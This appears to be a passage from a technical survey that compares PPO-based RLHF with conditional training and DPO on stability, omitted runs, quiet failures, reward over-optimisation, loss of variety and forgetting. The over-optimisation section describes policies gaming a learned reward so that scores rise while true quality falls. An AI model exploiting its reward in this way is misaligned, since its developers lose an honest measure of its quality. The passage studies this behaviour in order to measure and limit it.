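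*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduced OpenAI's summarisation project with Pythia models of several sizes, which shows that a complete recipe of this kind can work but not how much each component contributes. Evidence on single components is less complete, and it suggests that limiting total drift matters more for language models than limiting each update. *Secrets of RLHF* identified constraints on the policy as the key factor in making PPO work. In the film-review tests by Ramamurthy and colleagues, PPO runs varied about five times as much without a KL penalty, which limits total drift, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues did well without clipping, which limits each update.

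With later tuning, PPO beat DPO in the tests by Xu and colleagues. To get good results from PPO, however, a developer has to get many details right at once, and a mistake in one may look like a weakness of the algorithm.

### Is conditional training more stable?

Lu and colleagues say that Quark removes unwanted behaviour "more stably than alternative methods", and Hu and colleagues say that their offline losses make training more stable than PPO. Neither team measured how much results varied between seeds. Hu and colleagues support their claim partly by citing earlier research on how sensitive reinforcement learning is to seeds and settings.

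| Experiment | Repeated training runs | Conditional training | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Too few for error bars | Yes | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Korbak and colleagues | None reported for pretraining | Yes | Left out |
| Baheti and colleagues | Three seeds | No | Yes |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues, film reviews | Five runs | No | Yes |

Korbak and colleagues ran the search for harmful prompts ten times and restarted each fine-tuning run on language-understanding tasks three times. These repeats measure how much the test results vary for a given pretrained model, but a second pretraining run could still have produced different results.

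Conditional training should be steadier than PPO because it has no critic that can lag behind the policy and no probability ratio that needs clipping. Baheti and colleagues, whose method uses the ratio for the whole response, found that the loss could fluctuate hugely without clipping. If each of 50 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the ratio for the response is 1.05 to the power of 50, or about 11.5. PPO usually computes the ratio separately for each token, which makes such extremes less likely.

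In the same experiment, supervised training weighted by reward varied about as little between seeds as ordinary supervised training, or less. Conditional training uses the same likelihood loss, so it would probably behave similarly. DPO varied much more during training despite its fixed dataset and supervised loss, so neither feature guarantees stability.

Korbak and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having searched over the same learning rates and batch sizes for every training method. In all three tasks, conditional training worked best with the same values as ordinary pretraining, and the same was true when they fine-tuned a half-trained model. Reward-weighted regression on the toxicity task, by contrast, needed a batch 16 times as large as ordinary pretraining did. A developer with a working pretraining set-up can therefore probably add control tokens without retuning it.

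But conditional training also requires choosing the threshold for a good label or the number of groups, the reward to request, and how long to keep old samples. Lu and colleagues tried 2 to 10 groups, KL weights from 0 to 0.3, and 1 to 16 rounds of sampling. They describe gradual trade-offs between toxicity and fluency rather than a sudden collapse. Removing the KL penalty raised Quark's perplexity by about 5%, compared with 24% for PPO on film reviews. The tasks and rewards differed, so this is only weak evidence that Quark depends less on the penalty.

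Old samples slow improvement, but they may also make training more stable, because no single round can replace the whole pool. Neither the Quark experiments nor those with the feedback-conditional policy (FCP) of Luo and colleagues varied only the age of the samples.

Training with a conditional loss can also become unstable. In FCP, comments about length made the responses shorter and shorter. This feedback loop arose because the policy trained on its own output, as it does in PPO, so PPO can fail in the same way. Offline conditional training avoids the loop as well as the problems caused by PPO's critic and ratio. Quark avoids the critic and ratio problems but can still enter the loop.

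### The missing reinforcement learning runs

Korbak and colleagues left out their runs with KL-penalised reinforcement learning, mentioning them only in a footnote that gives no scores or settings. The runs' failure to compete with supervised fine-tuning has two possible interpretations.

One possible explanation is that the method is hard to use. The team had the right background, since Korbak, Perez and Buckley had already published a theoretical analysis of the method's objective. If they couldn't get competitive results with a reasonable amount of work, many other developers would struggle too.

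The other possibility is that the team didn't tune reinforcement learning enough. It searched separately over learning rates and batch sizes for each supervised objective, but it's unclear from the footnote whether it did the same for reinforcement learning. The models had only 124 million parameters, but Ramamurthy and colleagues got PPO to work on film reviews with a GPT-2 of that size.

The supervised runs were also unusually strong competition because they fine-tuned on 300 million or 1.66 billion tokens of scored text, which was 10% or 50% of the training budget. Korbak and colleagues note that other projects had used between 0.1% and 1.6% for fine-tuning. With so much scored text available, generating more helps less.

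The second reading seems at least as likely as the first, so the omission is weak evidence of how good a well-tuned policy could have been. It is better evidence of how much effort reinforcement learning takes, because the supervised methods gave usable results within the same project and reinforcement learning did not. If other teams also leave out failed runs, the published PPO results will make the method look more dependable than it is. Failed attempts at conditional training can also go unreported.

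### Quiet failures of conditional training

When PPO fails, its reward, KL divergence or response length often changes visibly. Conditional training can fail while its loss keeps falling, because a model can get better at predicting the training text while ignoring the control token. Developers can check for this by generating text with the high and low tokens and comparing the scores, which will be the same if the model is ignoring the token.

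New control tokens can also disrupt a model that has already been trained. Korbak and colleagues initialized the embeddings of their two tokens near the average of the existing embeddings, with a little noise, but performance still dropped at first when they switched to the conditional loss partway through pretraining. A short fine-tuning run might end before the model recovers.

Conditional training can also fail when the prompt itself resembles bad text. In Korbak and colleagues' search for harmful prompts, conditional models did better than ordinary ones on average, but the results for the most effective prompts were mixed. For toxicity, the most effective prompt against the ordinary model led to an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. For personal information, the conditional model did worse, with 0.058 detected items per character against the ordinary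 model's 0.036. The prompt that produced this result was a row of invented email addresses. Although the good token came before the prompt, the model probably continued the list.

Requesting a reward outside the training range can also produce irrelevant text, and training Quark only on its best group reduces fluency and variety. Both failures come from how developers use the labels, so stable training does not prevent them.

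### Over-optimising the reward

Over-optimisation happens when the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the standard test for it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements of every policy would cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

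They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, falls to 0.75 at 9, and reaches zero at 16. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Two methods with equal KL divergence therefore may not have optimised the reward equally hard, which complicates using it as a common budget.

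Offline losses have the same problem. Rafailov et al. (2024) tested DPO and two related losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, and the decline often began before the end of the first pass through the data. The policy can fit errors and chance patterns in the preference pairs even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit.

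No comparable curve appears to exist for conditional training. In theory, conditioning on a fixed dataset should behave much like best-of-n. A perfectly trained model that conditions on the top sixteenth of the reference model's responses has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats from the reference model, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. Neither method can make a response more than 16 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so rare gibberish with a mistakenly high score stays fairly rare. Repeated sampling removes this limit, and so does requesting a reward higher than any in the data.

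The few related measurements are mixed. Quark's summaries scored higher than PPO's on reward but lost to them when GPT-4 was the judge, which could be due to over-optimisation or just to Quark's summaries being shorter. FCP showed possible signs of avoiding reward hacking in maths. Each result comes from a single policy or training run. A proper test would vary the requested reward and the number of sampling rounds, then plot how the scores from a judge not used in training change.

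### Loss of variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compared models after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. The RLHF models generalised better to unfamiliar inputs, but their output was much less varied. Hu and colleagues noticed a milder loss of variety in their PPO model, whose answers repeatedly began with phrases such as "Here is" or "Here are some".

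Conditional training can also make a model's output less varied. In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, it lowered word variety across samples compared with ordinary pretraining but hardly increased repetition within a sample. Reward-weighted regression had the opposite effect. None of the methods tested caused a severe loss of variety.

Response length can distort these comparisons. When Baheti and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of distinct words by the total, PPO scored highest of their methods, but its answers were so short that they had little room to repeat a word. On distinct three-word sequences, PPO scored 0.546, compared with 0.727 for the most varied version of A-LoL.

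### Forgetting earlier abilities

Alignment training can also damage abilities that the model already had. Ouyang and colleagues countered this in PPO by adding a pretraining loss, which *OpenRLHF* also includes. Adding control tokens from the start of pretraining avoids the usual form of this problem, because there is no finished model to damage. Korbak and colleagues' conditional models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage.

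*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When models trained with each method performed similarly on a new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The KL divergence between the new and original models on the new task's prompts predicted how much a model would forget with either method.

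The source of the training text affects how far training moves a model from its original distribution. Suppose a model answers a sum with "The answer is 12" 30% of the time, with just "12" 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the full sentence, because the model already writes it often. A model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence from the original of −ln 0.3, or 1.2 nats. Supervised training on a dataset that contains only the bare number leads to an equally correct answer, but the KL divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats.

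Howard Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper *Retaining by Doing* attributes the reduced forgetting mainly to training on the model's own samples, rather than to the KL penalty or how reinforcement learning calculates advantages. Samples that were only approximately on-policy also reduced forgetting. But fresh samples don't prevent it entirely, since online training on chat alone made Lanchantin and colleagues' model worse at mathematics.

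If these findings carry over to conditional losses, Quark and ALT should cause less forgetting than conditional training on text by other writers, because they regularly sample from the policy. SteerLM's main training stage and the method of Hu and colleagues would carry a greater risk of forgetting, since both train on responses from people and other models. A direct test would train the same conditional loss on both kinds of text until the policies reached equal reward, then compare them on tasks not included in training.
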